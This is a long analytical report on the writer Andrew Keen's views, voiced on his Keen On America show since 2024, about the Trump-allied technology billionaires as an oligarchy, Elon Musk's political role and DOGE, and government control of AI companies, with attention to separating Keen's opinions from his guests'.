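# Andrew Keen on the tech oligarchy, Elon Musk and the politics of AI since 2024

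## Who is Andrew Keen, and how can his own views be told from his guests'?

Andrew Keen is a British-American writer and former internet entrepreneur who has criticised Silicon Valley, mostly from inside it, for about twenty years. He lives in San Francisco and hosts *Keen On America*, a daily interview show that he publishes on the newsletter platform Substack and as a podcast. Since the US election of November 2024, he has argued there that the technology billionaires allied with Donald Trump form an oligarchy, and that Elon Musk shows how dangerous so much private power can be. He also argues that almost nobody in public office is deciding what artificial intelligence should be used for.

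Keen makes these arguments mostly in conversation, and on most days a guest is making the case. Opinions that circulate under the show's name are therefore often not his. Anyone who wants to quote him has to know what he thought before 2024, how the show works, and which parts of a published episode are his.

### Start-ups and books

Keen was born in London, studied history at the University of London and political science at Berkeley, and taught at universities in Massachusetts before he went into business. In 1995 he founded Audiocafe.com, an internet music company, and raised money for it from Intel and the German software firm SAP. He was also its president and chief executive, according to *Andrew Keen*, his author page at Penguin Random House. The company folded in April 2000, and he worked for other technology firms for the next few years.

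In his first book, *The Cult of the Amateur* (2007), Keen argued that blogs, YouTube and Wikipedia gave away amateur work and so took income from the newspapers, record labels and publishers that paid professionals, including the editors who checked the facts. The law professor Lawrence Lessig, one of Keen's targets, replied with a long list of alleged errors. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, thought the book was a useful reality check but that Keen had spoiled it by exaggerating. In *Digital Vertigo* (2012), Keen made a similar complaint about social networks, which he thought deprived their users of privacy and solitude.

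Money became Keen's main subject in *The Internet Is Not the Answer* (2015). He thought the early enthusiasts were plainly mistaken to expect that a network with no centre would produce a less hierarchical society. In an interview carried by the Oklahoma radio station KGOU, he said that online markets tend towards a single winner, so they hollow out the middle class and leave a "tiny plutocratic elite" of entrepreneurs and technologists at the top. He added that the new companies were destroying jobs without creating others to replace them, and he compared their founders to the robber barons, the American industrial monopolists of the nineteenth century, a comparison that Publishers Weekly highlighted in its review of the book. Keen's remedy, a popular movement and a wave of legislation to constrain the internet giants, came from the same period. Richard Waters of the *Financial Times*, whose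 review ran as *Attacking the excesses and distortions of the Internet* (Los Angeles Times, 2015), found Keen indiscriminate on culture but much better on wealth and the hypocrisy of the wealthy. Waters did wonder how long the new business empires would last. Events have favoured Keen on that point, since Google, Apple, Amazon and Facebook are all far larger now than in 2015.

Keen set out his remedies in *How to Fix the Future* (2018). He drew on nearly 100 interviews (according to Kirkus Reviews' *How to Fix the Future*) and travelled to Estonia, Singapore, India and Germany to see what governments and start-ups were trying there. He told the journalist Noam Cohen, in *How Do We Ever Escape Surveillance Capitalism?*, that societies have always had five tools against robber barons: regulation, competitive innovation, education, the choices of workers and consumers, and social responsibility.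 His model was the slow reform of the food, labour and car industries. American carmakers sold what he called deathtraps until critics such as Ralph Nader exposed them in the 1960s, and he expected internet companies that made their money by watching users to be reformed in the same way. He thought that none of the tools would work alone and that "just regulating Big Tech" would not be enough. His ranking of the tools varied. In an April 2018 talk at Singapore Management University, he described regulation as the key, according to SMU's *How to fix the future* (2018). He told Cohen that regulation had achieved the most so far, particularly in Europe, but that education might matter more in the long run.

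Some of this has aged badly. Keen agreed with the financier George Soros that Facebook's days were numbered, at least in the long run, but its parent company still makes most of its money from advertising. Keen also admitted to Cohen that he had turned from writing polemics to proposing remedies partly because the market for polemics against Big Tech was nearly full.

Keen began criticising Silicon Valley's power before the Trump years. He told the public radio programme The World (2015) that Silicon Valley was improving the "bank balances and cultural power" of a few "techno-plutocrats". By 2018 he was also saying that the big companies had as much political power as the old monopolists. In both years he looked to the state to limit their power. That remedy assumes a government independent of the companies, an assumption that became much harder to make once some of their owners had allied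 themselves with a president.

### The show and its two formats

*Keen On America*, previously called *Keen On*, began in 2010 on TechCrunch, a technology news site, according to its Apple Podcasts listing. It reached episode 3,078 on 26 October 2026 with *A History of Cities in 32 Inventions* (Keen, 2026), an interview with the British journalist Jonn Elledge about why cities produced writing, laws and accountancy. The episode takes its title from Elledge's new book.

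In the usual format, an author comes on with a book, Keen asks the questions, and the author does most of the arguing. Keen likes to be provocative, so his questions often contain an opinion, but he may only be trying it out. According to the notes to an episode about Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, reproduced on the podcast directory moon.fm, Keen asked his guest whether history would forgive Bezos for collaborating with Trump if his plans for space succeeded. The notes label this an objection and record "Andrew's verdict" separately. Quoting the question alone would make Keen seem to be defending Bezos when he was testing his guest.

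The other format is *That Was The Week*, a weekly argument about technology news with Keith Teare, who writes a newsletter of the same name. It is the better place to look for Keen's opinions, because Teare puts a position to him and he pushes back. The two were already calling it their regular weekly show in episode 1,449 of Keen On America, recorded in 2023.

Teare, born in Scarborough in 1954, helped start Cyberia, Britain's first internet café, and Easynet, an early internet provider. He then founded RealNames, an internet addressing company that closed in 2002. He now runs SignalRank, which publishes an index of leading private companies. People sometimes call him a co-founder of TechCrunch, but Michael Arrington started the site in 2005, when he and Teare were partners in a firm called Archimedes Ventures. In 2018 Arrington accused Teare of inflating his role, and Teare replied that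 he had supported the site in its early days and had never presented himself as its founder.

Teare campaigned against racism in Britain from 1979 and in 1988 published *Under Siege*, a book on racist violence, under a pen name because far-right groups were targeting activists. In February 2025 the vice-president, J.D. Vance, gave a speech in Paris telling European governments to worry less about AI safety and more about opportunity. Discussing the speech on the show, Keen reminded Teare of his "left-wing communist activism" and asked how he squared it with applauding Republicans. Teare's answer, in Keen's transcript of 15 February 2025, is the core of his case for the industry. He said that technological innovation goes with economic growth and growth goes with social good, so a progressive who wants people to live well has to support growth. The argument depends mostly on the link between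 growth and social good, which Teare asserted without saying who receives the proceeds, a question Keen had been asking since 2015.

Teare is not simply a Trump partisan, however. In his introduction to a 2024 episode on the coming election, Keen reported that Teare had called Trump a "big no no". Teare also praised Vance's speech but agreed with the investor Albert Wenger that its America-first framing was jingoistic. Teare has a business interest in the industry he defends. Keen has a tie to it as well, since his wife is Google's vice-president of litigation and discovery, as he discloses in his published biography.

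### Whose opinion is it?

Episodes usually come with show notes, which contain a written introduction and often a list of takeaways. Some also have a transcript. As a working rule, this report credits Keen with what he writes in the first person or asserts under his own name in a transcript. It attributes the takeaways and the quotation at the top of the page to the guest, unless Keen says the same thing in the transcript.

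Keen's first-person introductions are the clearest evidence of his own views. In the notes to an undated episode about an issue of Teare's newsletter entitled "I'm With Musk", he describes Teare's admiration for Musk, then writes "I'm more ambivalent" and "I disagree". Other introductions are less helpful. In the one for 15 February 2025, Keen reports several opinions of Vance's speech without claiming any as his own. Teare found it a breath of fresh air, unnamed others would call it "MAGA putridity" (Keen's phrase), and Wenger held a bit of both views.

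The same episode shows why the takeaways need checking. According to the first, Vance's message "prompted" European regulators to retreat. The evidence given is that the European Union dropped a planned directive on AI liability and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute. The claim is not attributed to any speaker. In the transcript, Keen puts much the same idea to Teare as a summary of what Teare had written, but Teare replies that he "wouldn't give too much credit just to the speech", which he saw as a symptom of a wider change of mood. The takeaway is therefore firmer than anything Teare said in the episode. Only the last of the five takeaways names him.

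Keen's use of AI may explain this. Later in the conversation he says he is using AI "more and more to summarize these conversations" and does not need a large editorial staff. He does not say which summaries he means, so readers can't tell from the page whether he chose a given phrase, edited it or merely let it through. This matters a good deal when the phrase is a political judgement that a reader wants to hold Keen to, but little when it only records that a company raised money.

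Keen also makes small mistakes. In his introduction to the 2024 election episode, he misspells the technology investor David Sacks's name as "Sachs", though he spells it correctly in the notes on "I'm With Musk".

Transcripts are better evidence, but they contain errors. The one for 15 February renders the Chinese AI company DeepSeek as "DeepSea" and *The Wall Street Journal* as "the German". More seriously, it seems to attribute some of Keen's words to Teare. In a passage under Teare's name, the speaker describes a panel of venture capitalists he had attended in San Francisco that week. A few minutes later Keen says, "As I said, I was at an event this week", so the earlier passage was almost certainly his. Important quotations can be checked against the recording.

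Even a sentence that is certainly Keen's may not be his last word. He calls ambivalence his middle name, and he talks in public nearly every day, in response to whatever has just happened. His statements need their dates, and these are the events behind them:

- **5 November 2024:** Trump wins the presidential election.
- **20 January 2025:** Trump takes office for the second time. On the same day he creates the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Musk led in the first months of the term.
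- **30 May 2025:** Musk leaves the government.
- **12 June 2026:** Shares in SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, begin trading on the Nasdaq exchange, as Michigan Public (2026) reported.

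## Are the technology billionaires around Trump an oligarchy?

Five days before Donald Trump's second inauguration, Joe Biden warned Americans that an oligarchy was taking shape in their country. At the ceremony Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos stood in front of many of Trump's Cabinet picks, some of whom would soon influence their businesses, as Putterman (2025) reported in *Is the United States turning into an oligarchy?* Keen and Teare argued over the same word early in 2025, in episode 2317, *Is Trump's America now an Oligarchy?*

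Teare had written in his newsletter that there was no oligarchy, "just technologists with a passion for change and, of course, self-interest". Keen sets out the rest of Teare's case in his notes to the Keen On America episode. Teare evidently thinks the word doesn't fit because an oligarchy would have to be a single group in control of the country, while Musk, Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, are competitors who each want influence, as businessmen do. By his account, they moved towards Trump because they thought the Biden administration had regulated them too much.

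Keen replied that the billionaires are "effectively" an oligarchy, whether or not they agree on everything, because they are enormously rich and have enormous influence on what he calls MAGA's "national capitalism". He called them a textbook example of what Aristotle meant by "rule by the rich".

Keen calls the movement's economic programme "national capitalism". He doesn't itemise it, so it is hard to say how much of it the billionaires shaped, but they clearly shaped some. The journalist Jacob Silverman, who wrote a book on Silicon Valley's turn to the right, told the economist Paul Krugman (2025) in the interview *Gilded Rage* that the crypto industry became the biggest donor of any industry in the 2024 election and helped to set policy. Trump dropped his objections to crypto and went into the business himself. But Musk failed to save the electric vehicle mandate, and the sweeping tariffs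 of April 2025, surely the most national part of the programme, matched a scheme that Krugman found in a book by Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser.

### What Aristotle wrote

Keen's phrase is a fair paraphrase of Book III, chapter 8 of Aristotle's *Politics*. Aristotle calls a government an oligarchy when it is "in the hands of the rich, be they few or be they more". The rich are few everywhere, but he considered this incidental. He distinguished oligarchy from democracy by wealth, because he used "democracy" to mean rule by the poor.

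The chapter before it adds a condition that Keen leaves out, that oligarchs govern in their own interest. Aristotle sorts governments by whether one person, a few or many hold supreme power, and by whether they use it for the common good or for themselves. A few people who govern for everyone are an aristocracy. Oligarchy is the corrupt form of aristocracy, in which the wealthy govern for the wealthy.

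Neither chapter requires the rich to agree with one another, so Aristotle does not support Teare on unity. Teare also concedes that the billionaires are self-interested, and self-interest is what turns an aristocracy into an oligarchy. Keen records that Teare argued on another weekly episode that it is "not hard" to be a billionaire in Silicon Valley today. If so, the group is easier to join than most ruling classes, but it can still be an oligarchy because Aristotle's test is wealth rather than birth.

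Teare can still deny that the billionaires rule, and this objection is stronger. Aristotle was describing cities governed by men of property. In his first kind of oligarchy, a fairly large body of moderately rich men has the leisure to manage public affairs, and the law is supreme. Musk held a government post for four months, but Zuckerberg, Bezos and Altman have never held one. Keen relies on the word "effectively" to get from influence to rule, and he offers no other support for that step. In the notes to another weekly episode, he left the question open, asking whether MAGA had invited men like Musk and the investor David Sacks to Washington, or whether "the real powers-that-be" were imposing a regime of their own.

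### Power without office

A few pages later, Aristotle suggests how people without office might rule. Solon, the Athenian lawgiver, kept ordinary citizens out of individual offices but let them elect the officials and call them to account. Aristotle considered those two powers the greatest of all. On that view, Keen needs to show that billionaires outside the Cabinet, such as Zuckerberg, can choose the people who govern and punish them afterwards.

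The technology billionaires help choose who governs. In 2024, 300 billionaires gave 19 per cent of all political contributions, according to a *New York Times* analysis that Krugman (2026) cites in *Meet the New Bosses, Worse Than the Old Bosses*. That is a large share for 300 people, but other donors gave most of the money, and many of the 300 have nothing to do with technology.

The technologists do not hold most of America's private wealth. The economist Eric Zwick told Keen in September 2026, in the episode *Three Million Millionaires*, that about three million Americans own private businesses and are worth at least $5 million each. They average $25 million, or about $75 trillion in total, more than ten times the combined wealth of the 400 richest Americans on the *Forbes* list. They include beer distributors and dentists with regional chains, live in every congressional district, and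 fund political candidates. If the rich rule America, these business owners have at least as good a claim to be the rulers as Musk does. Keen took Zwick's book as proof that the American Dream is still alive, a reading in tension with the idea of "rule by the rich".

Musk's break with Trump in 2025 is the best test so far of whether the technology billionaires can punish those who govern, and Musk lost. Silverman concluded, in his conversation with Krugman that October, that "power still lies with Trump". Most of Musk's friends in the industry stayed close to the president. Krugman was reminded of the Russian oligarchs who had backed Vladimir Putin and believed that they had bought him. Unlike some of them, Musk came to little harm, which Silverman attributed to the Pentagon's need for SpaceX to launch its satellites.

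The historian Quinn Slobodian centres his account on that kind of dependence, arguing in Chicago Booth's *How 'Muskism' Is Changing American Capitalism* that the technology billionaires want to turn the government into a dependent client. A president can't easily ruin a billionaire the government depends on, even though the billionaire can't dismiss the president. This gives the billionaire real power, which Aristotle's categories don't describe well.

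Some scholars therefore define oligarchy without requiring that oligarchs rule. The law professor Julie Cohen, in *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* (2025), defines it as extreme concentrations of wealth that their owners use to gain lasting personal advantage. She argues that the usual tools of economic regulation barely touch the power of the technology oligarchs, and that nobody has ever made them accept more accountability in return for greater scale. Keen's billionaires fit this definition much more easily than Aristotle's. But calling them oligarchs in Cohen's sense is a weaker charge, because it doesn't imply that they govern the country. The Princeton political theorist Jan-Werner Müller thinks that Musk and others like him now "aspire to govern" as well, and that their new visibility could make them more vulnerable politically.

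### Rivals who move together

Teare's point about competition deserves a better answer than Keen gave it. Musk and Altman, who founded OpenAI together and have fought over it for years, are plainly not running the country together. But competition can also push rivals to act alike, as Jacob Weisberg, who wrote a book on Trump's collaborators, explained to Keen in *Eight Profiles in Cowardice*. The technology companies removed Trump from their platforms almost in unison after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, and their owners made peace with him in much the same way four years later. Their excuse, Weisberg said, is that standing up to Trump would give their rivals an advantage. On this account, Bezos gave way because his space company, Blue Origin, might lose government contracts to SpaceX.

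The men also know one another well enough to form a ruling class, whose members don't have to be friends. Silverman told the news site WhoWhatWhy that he was writing about a few dozen people who share private group chats, invest in the same companies and have been radicalising each other.

But Weisberg's evidence also counts against Keen. People who fall into line because they fear losing contracts are behaving more like courtiers than rulers. Keen asked him whether the investor Marc Andreessen deserved some credit for backing Trump early. Weisberg said no, because Andreessen had acted out of self-interest.

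Teare's explanation for the move towards Trump is partly right. Silverman accepts that the industry had real complaints about Biden. The administration proposed a tax on unrealised capital gains, which alarmed people who hold shares in start-ups, and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, was serious about competition. Silverman still thinks that the Biden years were good for technology companies, and that their owners mostly resented the first challenge to their power. Regulation under Biden can't explain Peter Thiel's politics, since he has been on the right since college. If rich men acquired control of a government to escape regulation, the result would still be an oligarchy in Aristotle's sense.

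### Does capitalism need democracy's permission?

In March 2026 Vinod Khosla, a billionaire venture capitalist who has invested in OpenAI, posted on X that "capitalism is by permission of democracy". He had reason to worry that voters might withdraw that permission, because he also thought that 80 per cent of jobs could vanish by 2030 and that fear of AI was strongly influencing American politics, as Munis (2026) reported in *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla thinks 80% of jobs could vanish*.

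Keen and Teare argued about Khosla's view in *Symbolic Capitalism vs. Symbolic Democracy*, episode 2842. Teare agreed with Khosla. He thought a government keeps its power however big a company becomes, unless the government is corrupt. Keen called this naive. He expects the relationship to reverse once AI companies are worth $10 trillion or $15 trillion, as much as the output of whole countries, so that "Capitalism permits government." He wrote in his takeaways that the people who run such companies "won't lobby politicians" but will "replace them".

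The comparison with national economies is weaker than it sounds, because a company's valuation is the price investors put on all its future profits, while a country's GDP is what it produces in a single year. A company worth as much as Germany's GDP would not have Germany's income, and it would have no courts or police. Keen doesn't explain how a high share price would give a company the power to replace a government. The prediction also implies that companies still needed governments' permission in 2025, if the relation will reverse only when companies reach that size.

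Later events have weakened Keen's example, which now looks like a very literal case of capitalism by permission. He described the quarrel between the US government and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as "a sneak preview of the future". Three months later, as Keen reported in *Payback's a Bitch, Baby!*, the Commerce Department told Anthropic and OpenAI that they needed its approval for who could buy their most advanced models. It also forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for nearly three weeks.

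Teare's exception for corrupt governments may matter more than he intended. Krugman describes the presidency as more or less openly for sale and cites a *Forbes* estimate that Trump has added $4.2 billion to his fortune since returning to office. If Krugman is right, Teare's rule implies that big companies can have political power in Trump's America, though they would be buying it from a president who could sell to someone else.

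Keen isn't entirely against rule by businessmen. He borrows the term "symbolic capitalist" from the technology writer Om Malik, who argues that value now comes more from stories and reputation than from products. Keen thinks Amodei is a good example of the symbolic capitalists who will usurp the politicians, and he calls this the good news. The bad news is that Musk and Thiel are symbolic capitalists too. This is close to Aristotle's distinction between aristocracy and oligarchy, and it leaves open the old question of what the public could do about a good ruler who turned bad.

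### How far Keen agrees with his guests

The journalist Noam Cohen gave a more radical version of the case on Keen's show in March 2026. He pointed to the photograph of the technology founders at Trump's inauguration and called Trump their "vessel". He wanted a society without billionaires and wanted the state to nationalise AI.

Keen shares the alarm about the founders' power, but a president they controlled would not have thrown out the richest of them. He also disagrees with Cohen about the remedies. That same month Keen praised the head of a leading AI company: "Whether you like Amodei or not, at least he's a leader." In June, in the notes to Keen On America's *The Trouble with Trillionaires*, he described a book by the Stanford economist Mordecai Kurz as one of the most urgent cases yet for fundamental reform of American capitalism, which is much less drastic than abolishing billionaires.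 He comes closest to Cohen on ownership. When Sacks spread a rumour that OpenAI had offered the government a 50 per cent stake in a sovereign wealth fund, Keen wrote that public investment in AI might not be such a bad thing. A public stake would give taxpayers a share of the profits without necessarily giving them control, so this isn't nationalisation either.

Silverman claimed that there is no liberal counterweight among technology leaders. The Keen On America notes to his interview about *Gilded Rage* list this as the fifth takeaway, but don't present it as Keen's view. Silverman expected no serious opposition from Tim Cook of Apple or Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. He saw an active right-wing faction and a passive centre-right majority. Keen's contribution to the notes is a joke about the angry billionaires: "Maybe we should take away their money. It might cheer them up."

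By March 2026 Keen had made an exception for Amodei, who was suing the Trump administration. Keen wrote that nobody else in Silicon Valley had the nerve to behave as Amodei did. He still accepted Silverman's claim about everyone else, and one chief executive who needs the government's approval for his customers is not much of a counterweight.

Keen also keeps some distance from guests who think that America has always been an oligarchy. The sociologist Charles Derber told him that the country has never been genuinely democratic and that most Americans understand that the very wealthy run it. Keen objected that the people then protesting in Minneapolis were angry about the conduct of the immigration police, which had little to do with economics. He ended his summary of Derber's hopes for a populist revival with "At least according to Charles Derber".

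In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy* (Krugman, 2026), Krugman traces the concentration of wealth to the turn to the right in the 1980s, and blames low taxes on capital and weak antitrust enforcement. He thinks AI would have done far less damage if it had arrived in the more equal America of the 1950s. Silverman focuses on the billionaires' grievances and friendships. For Keen, these men are an oligarchy simply because they are very rich and Trump listens to them. He has never tested the word "oligarchy" against specific criteria, as he did with "fascism". When the writer Jonathan Rauch argued on the show that Trump is a fascist, in Keen On's *Yes, It's Fascism*, Keen was "not totally convinced" because he could find no equivalent of the trauma of the First World War, the youth of the fascist leaders or their mass rallies.

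## What does Keen think Elon Musk's political role shows?

Keen was worried about Musk before Trump returned to office. In 2024 the AI critic Gary Marcus came on Keen's show to argue, as Keen summarised it, that billionaires such as Sam Altman were building an AI future for themselves, not for everyone else. Keen and Teare discussed the subject the next day, and Teare called optimism a "false God" because people have a responsibility to build a better future, not just hope for one. Keen replied, according to the Keen On America notes, that our "supposedly common future" is exposed to the whims of "imminent trillionaires" like Musk, whose wealth and power were eclipsing those of most nation-states.

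The comparison with nation-states is loose, but the worry about whims doesn't depend on it. A very rich man can change his mind about a war, an election or a technology, and nobody can overrule him, however good his politics are. Musk gave close to $300 million to Trump's 2024 campaign, according to Michigan Public's *Tech journalist says Trump and Musk intense feud is 'worrisome'* (2025), and then joined the administration he had helped to elect.

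Keen was less critical of Musk in the episode on Teare's newsletter "I'm With Musk", probably from December 2024. Teare thought that without Musk there would be no positive story to tell about modernisation and growth. Keen agreed that progressives had "childishly vilified" Musk. But he rejected the idea, which he called Randian after the novelist Ayn Rand, that innovators are naturally progressive because they say they want to improve everyone's lot. He divided Silicon Valley's builders into a right wing (Musk, Sacks, Thiel and Andreessen) and a left wing (the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Reid Hoffman and the investor Michael Moritz), and added, "I know which I prefer."

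This is a fair reply to Teare, but it is hard to reconcile with the earlier warning. If the problem is that one man's whims can redirect everyone's future, preferring left-wing billionaires doesn't solve it. Keen has since alternated between objecting to Musk's power and to Musk himself.

### From woke to DOGE

Keen and Teare argued about Musk's work in government in a Keen On America episode from about 8 February 2025, less than three weeks into Trump's second term. The episode notes describe a week in which Silicon Valley went "from Woke to DOGE" and began the "Palo-Altification" of Washington.

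Teare supported DOGE's mission to modernise government and reduce its spending. He pictured society as a layered cake, with economics at the bottom, politics in the middle and social life on top. Keen asked why anyone should take that order for granted. His question is central to their disagreement about DOGE, because people who lose a benefit or a clinic can't wait for growth to reach them.

Keen also disliked DOGE's aggressive methods and worried about vulnerable people in the United States and abroad. When he mentioned people abroad, he was presumably thinking of the US Agency for International Development, the main American aid agency, which DOGE was then dismantling.

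The two men treated DOGE as part of a wider change in the industry. Google and Amazon had dropped diversity initiatives. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had hired Daniel Penny, a former marine whom a jury had acquitted two months earlier over the death of a man he put in a chokehold on the New York subway. Google had also removed its pledge not to use AI for weapons. The introduction to the notes describes Google as "embracing" AI weapons technology, which goes further than the takeaway below it, because removing the pledge allows Google to build weapons but doesn't show that it has. Teare, who calls himself a globalist, said he was "documenting and charting" the new cooperation between technology companies and the national interest, which falls short of endorsing it.

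Feldmann (2025) reported in *Elon, we hardly knew ye* that DOGE had eliminated some 280,000 jobs by the time Musk left on 30 May 2025. Job cuts are a poor guide to savings because civilian pay is a small part of federal spending. Musk had talked before the election of saving $2 trillion, but in April 2025 he told a Cabinet meeting that he expected to save about $150 billion in the next fiscal year. Congress then took up a budget bill that he said would add $2.5 trillion to the deficit. DOGE therefore failed at Teare's second aim, lower spending, by Musk's own account. The job cuts are not evidence of modernisation either, because an agency can cut staff without replacing its old computers.

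Keen's objection to the method has held up better. Congress never created DOGE as a department. According to MPR News (2025), Musk was an unpaid adviser limited to 130 working days who led DOGE in practice, while the administration tried to argue otherwise in court. People who lost jobs or aid could not easily tell who had made the decision, which makes it hard to hold anyone responsible.

### The bid for OpenAI

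On 15 February 2025, Keen asked Teare whether Musk's offer of about $100 billion for the nonprofit arm of OpenAI was just "froth".

Teare thought Musk's bid was clever. OpenAI started as a nonprofit, and Altman wanted to get rid of the nonprofit arm or fold it into the business. To do that he had to put a value on it, and he had every reason to keep that value low. The bid publicly set a very high price. The board would then have to value the nonprofit properly or abandon the conversion, and either result would hurt Altman.

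Keen first asked whether Musk simply hated Altman and resented no longer being part of a company he had co-founded. He pointed out that Anthropic and Google would gain most from a weaker OpenAI. Teare replied that Musk had his own AI company, xAI, to think of. He added that Musk sincerely believed Altman had stolen the idea of OpenAI from him, which Teare thought was mostly wrong. Keen concluded that there was "a method to Musk's madness".

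OpenAI's board rejected the offer, and the company carried out a major for-profit restructuring later in 2025. Musk, who had given OpenAI about $40 million in its early years, asked a court to reverse the restructuring. The trial opened in Oakland on 28 April 2026, as KQED's *How ‘Muskism’ is Reshaping America* reported that day.

By then Teare's commercial explanation looked stronger. Quinn Slobodian told KQED that xAI was far behind OpenAI and Anthropic and was spending about a billion dollars a month, so the lawsuit also served to slow a competitor. Personal rivalry may still have mattered. Aman Verjee, an investor who used to work at PayPal, said on Keen On America that competitiveness was driving Musk as OpenAI's valuation passed SpaceX's.

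### The break with Trump

Musk's alliance with Trump lasted less than a year. In an interview on 27 May 2025, Musk criticised the budget bill for increasing the deficit and undermining DOGE's work, and on 3 June he called it a "disgusting abomination". Two days later, he and the president were exchanging threats and insults in public. In July he formed his own party, as Ma (2025) reported in *Musk forms the America Party and Sam Altman backs ‘techno-capitalism’*.

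In *What the inevitable end of the Trump-Musk partnership says*, the media scholar Anstead (2025) traced the split to a real political difference and expected influence in the White House to move away from Silicon Valley billionaires who want smaller government. Slobodian came closer to Keen's 2024 warning. He told Democracy Now! that the quarrel was a sign of how dangerous it is to leave the American economy and politics in the hands of two people.

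NASA's experience supports Keen's point about whims, although in this case they were the president's. Trump withdrew his nomination of Jared Isaacman to run the agency just as Musk was leaving the government, and Isaacman thought Musk's departure was the main reason. Trump nominated Isaacman again on 4 November, according to the timeline in *Trump–Musk feud*. If Isaacman was right, NASA went without its intended head for months because Trump and Musk had fallen out.

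### "Is Elon Human?"

Keen's most personal attack on Musk came in mid-March 2026, in an episode called "Is Elon Human?". His guest was Charles Steel, a London investor who had published a book on how Musk thinks. Keen opens the notes by placing himself among those who "loathe" Musk, with none of the ambivalence of "I'm With Musk". His reasons are political: Musk's courting of Trump, the "DOGE fiasco", his embrace of far-right groups, and what he did to Twitter, which Keen calls a safe space for misanthropes.

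Steel offered a more sympathetic explanation. He thinks bullying at school, high-functioning autism and an abusive father shaped Musk's mind, and that Musk got over a youthful crisis about the meaning of life by reading *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Steel finds three traits in him: hyper-rationality, which many founders share; existential angst, which some share; and belligerence, which hardly any share. In Steel's account, Musk treats the scientific method as a secular religion in which anyone may criticise anything, and "wokeness" as a rival religion that he must destroy.

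Keen granted that Steel might be right to see a worldview there, though he found it self-serving and often childish. But Steel's explanation leaves out what bothers Keen, the question that heads one part of the conversation: "Why is it always the right?" A cruel father and a taste for Douglas Adams don't explain that, since plenty of people had miserable childhoods and don't promote far-right parties.

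Keen himself suggested that Musk is stuck in a Hobbesian state of nature, alone, narcissistic and unable to read other people, and that he is making this condition seem normal. Hobbes is an odd choice because, although he called life in the state of nature solitary, his main point was that people there are roughly equal. Even the weakest can kill the strongest, so everyone has reason to accept a common authority. Musk is about as far from that equality as anyone alive. A better use of Hobbes would be to ask what authority a man in Musk's position has any reason to accept.

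Keen also called Musk the "anti-Dario", contrasting him with Dario Amodei. This is another judgement of character, and it is consistent with the preference for left-wing builders that Keen had expressed more than a year earlier.

### Stars and gutter

SpaceX sold shares to the public on 12 June 2026. A few days earlier, Hendrix (2026), in *Contemplating 'Muskism' and the Age of Trillionaires*, reported that the company planned to offer about 556 million shares at $135 each, which would raise $75 billion and value it at $1.77 trillion. Keen, in *Up to the Stars and Down into the Gutter*, puts the value at $2 trillion, about 13 per cent higher, and declares Musk "officially, a trillionaire".

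The title of episode 2941 comes from Oscar Wilde's line about people in the gutter who look at the stars, and Keen uses it to contrast two sides of Musk. He praises the Musk of SpaceX as a "defiant genius" who bet everything on a reusable rocket. But he also writes that Musk had spent the same week stoking anti-immigrant riots in Belfast from his platform, X, and repeated his support for Tommy Robinson, the English anti-Islam activist.

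The charge about Belfast rests on Keen's description of the posts, which he doesn't quote. His word "stoked" could mean anything from calling for a riot to making an inflammatory comment on the news. Musk had already supported Robinson in September 2025, when he spoke by video link to a rally Robinson organised in London.

Teare deals with the contradiction by separating Musk the entrepreneur, whom he is in awe of, from Musk the man, of whom he says, "I'm not even sure I like him." Keen thinks Teare seems to excuse Musk's support for Robinson, and he finds the story of a good Elon and a bad one "too convenient". He sees an "awkward symbiosis" between the two. Musk promises abundance in space, while politics on earth is about scarce land and fear of immigrants. Keen's examples of this politics are Trump, Robinson and that weekend's Swiss referendum on capping the country's population at 10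 million.

This argument is weak. The flotation and the riots happened in the same week, but that doesn't prove they are connected, and Swiss voters can want fewer people in their country without a rocket company's influence. Musk founded SpaceX in 2002 and ran it for many years without any reputation for far-right politics. Jeff Bezos also owns a rocket company, and he doesn't campaign for Robinson. Nor does Musk oppose all immigration. In December 2024 he threatened Trump's supporters with "war" to defend H-1B visas, which let American companies hire skilled foreigners, and Trump took his side, according to Fortune (2025).

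There is better evidence for a link than Keen gives, and some of it is corporate. xAI had absorbed X, and SpaceX then absorbed xAI, so the company Keen admires owns the platform he condemns. Investors could not buy the rocket business separately. Slobodian told KQED that the main purpose of the flotation was to raise money for xAI, in which case SpaceX was funding the side of Musk that Keen criticizes.

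The other piece concerns what Musk sells. Slobodian, who discussed the fusion of rockets and far-right ideology with New Lines Magazine, compares two of Musk's cars in his conversation with Chicago Booth. In the Obama years, Musk sold the Tesla Roadster as a way to help stop climate change and still have a beautiful car. The later Cybertruck is for people who expect the grid to fail and want to be safe when it does. Slobodian concludes that Musk now offers "protection rather than prosperity", and that his ideology depends on a constant supply of threats. Fear helps sell protection, and portraying immigrants as a threat is an old and reliable way to create it.

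*MUSKISM*, a Creative Process interview about the book Slobodian wrote with the technology writer Ben Tarnoff, also suggests that Musk's habit of calling most people "NPCs", the background characters in a video game, excludes them even more completely than a racial hierarchy would. That fits Keen's remark that Musk can't read other people.

This evidence makes Keen's suspicion reasonable, but it doesn't show that one thing causes the other. Slobodian's two cars suggest that the link is recent, because the same ambitions were once sold with much more optimism. Keen also weakens his case at the end when he concludes that "maybe it's not just Elon", since most of us are in the gutter and looking up. If nearly everyone shares this condition, it can't explain what is peculiar about Musk.

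### What the government buys from him

Slobodian and Tarnoff, by contrast, treat "Muskism" as a structural model rather than a personality, according to Boston University's *Quinn Slobodian on Understanding Muskism and the Politics of Tech Power*. In their view, Musk has never been a libertarian and has spent thirty years connecting his companies to the state. His first company, Zip2, used the government's GPS satellites, and SpaceX became a military contractor during the war on terror. SpaceX also complained to the Government Accountability Office about a contract awarded to a rival, which pushed the government towards a form of contracting that suited SpaceX better.

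Slobodian and Tarnoff call the result "state symbiosis", because both sides gain. Slobodian rejects the term "crony capitalism" because cronies usually protect backward industries, while Musk has advanced his. SpaceX has cut the cost of putting mass into orbit by more than 90 per cent. But the state has also become dependent on SpaceX, which carries out about 90 per cent of American orbital launches and about half of the world's. Its Starlink network has more than 11,000 satellites, and the Ukrainian army relies on it. Tarnoff pointed out that Musk has at times limited the connection there, which may have altered the course of the war.

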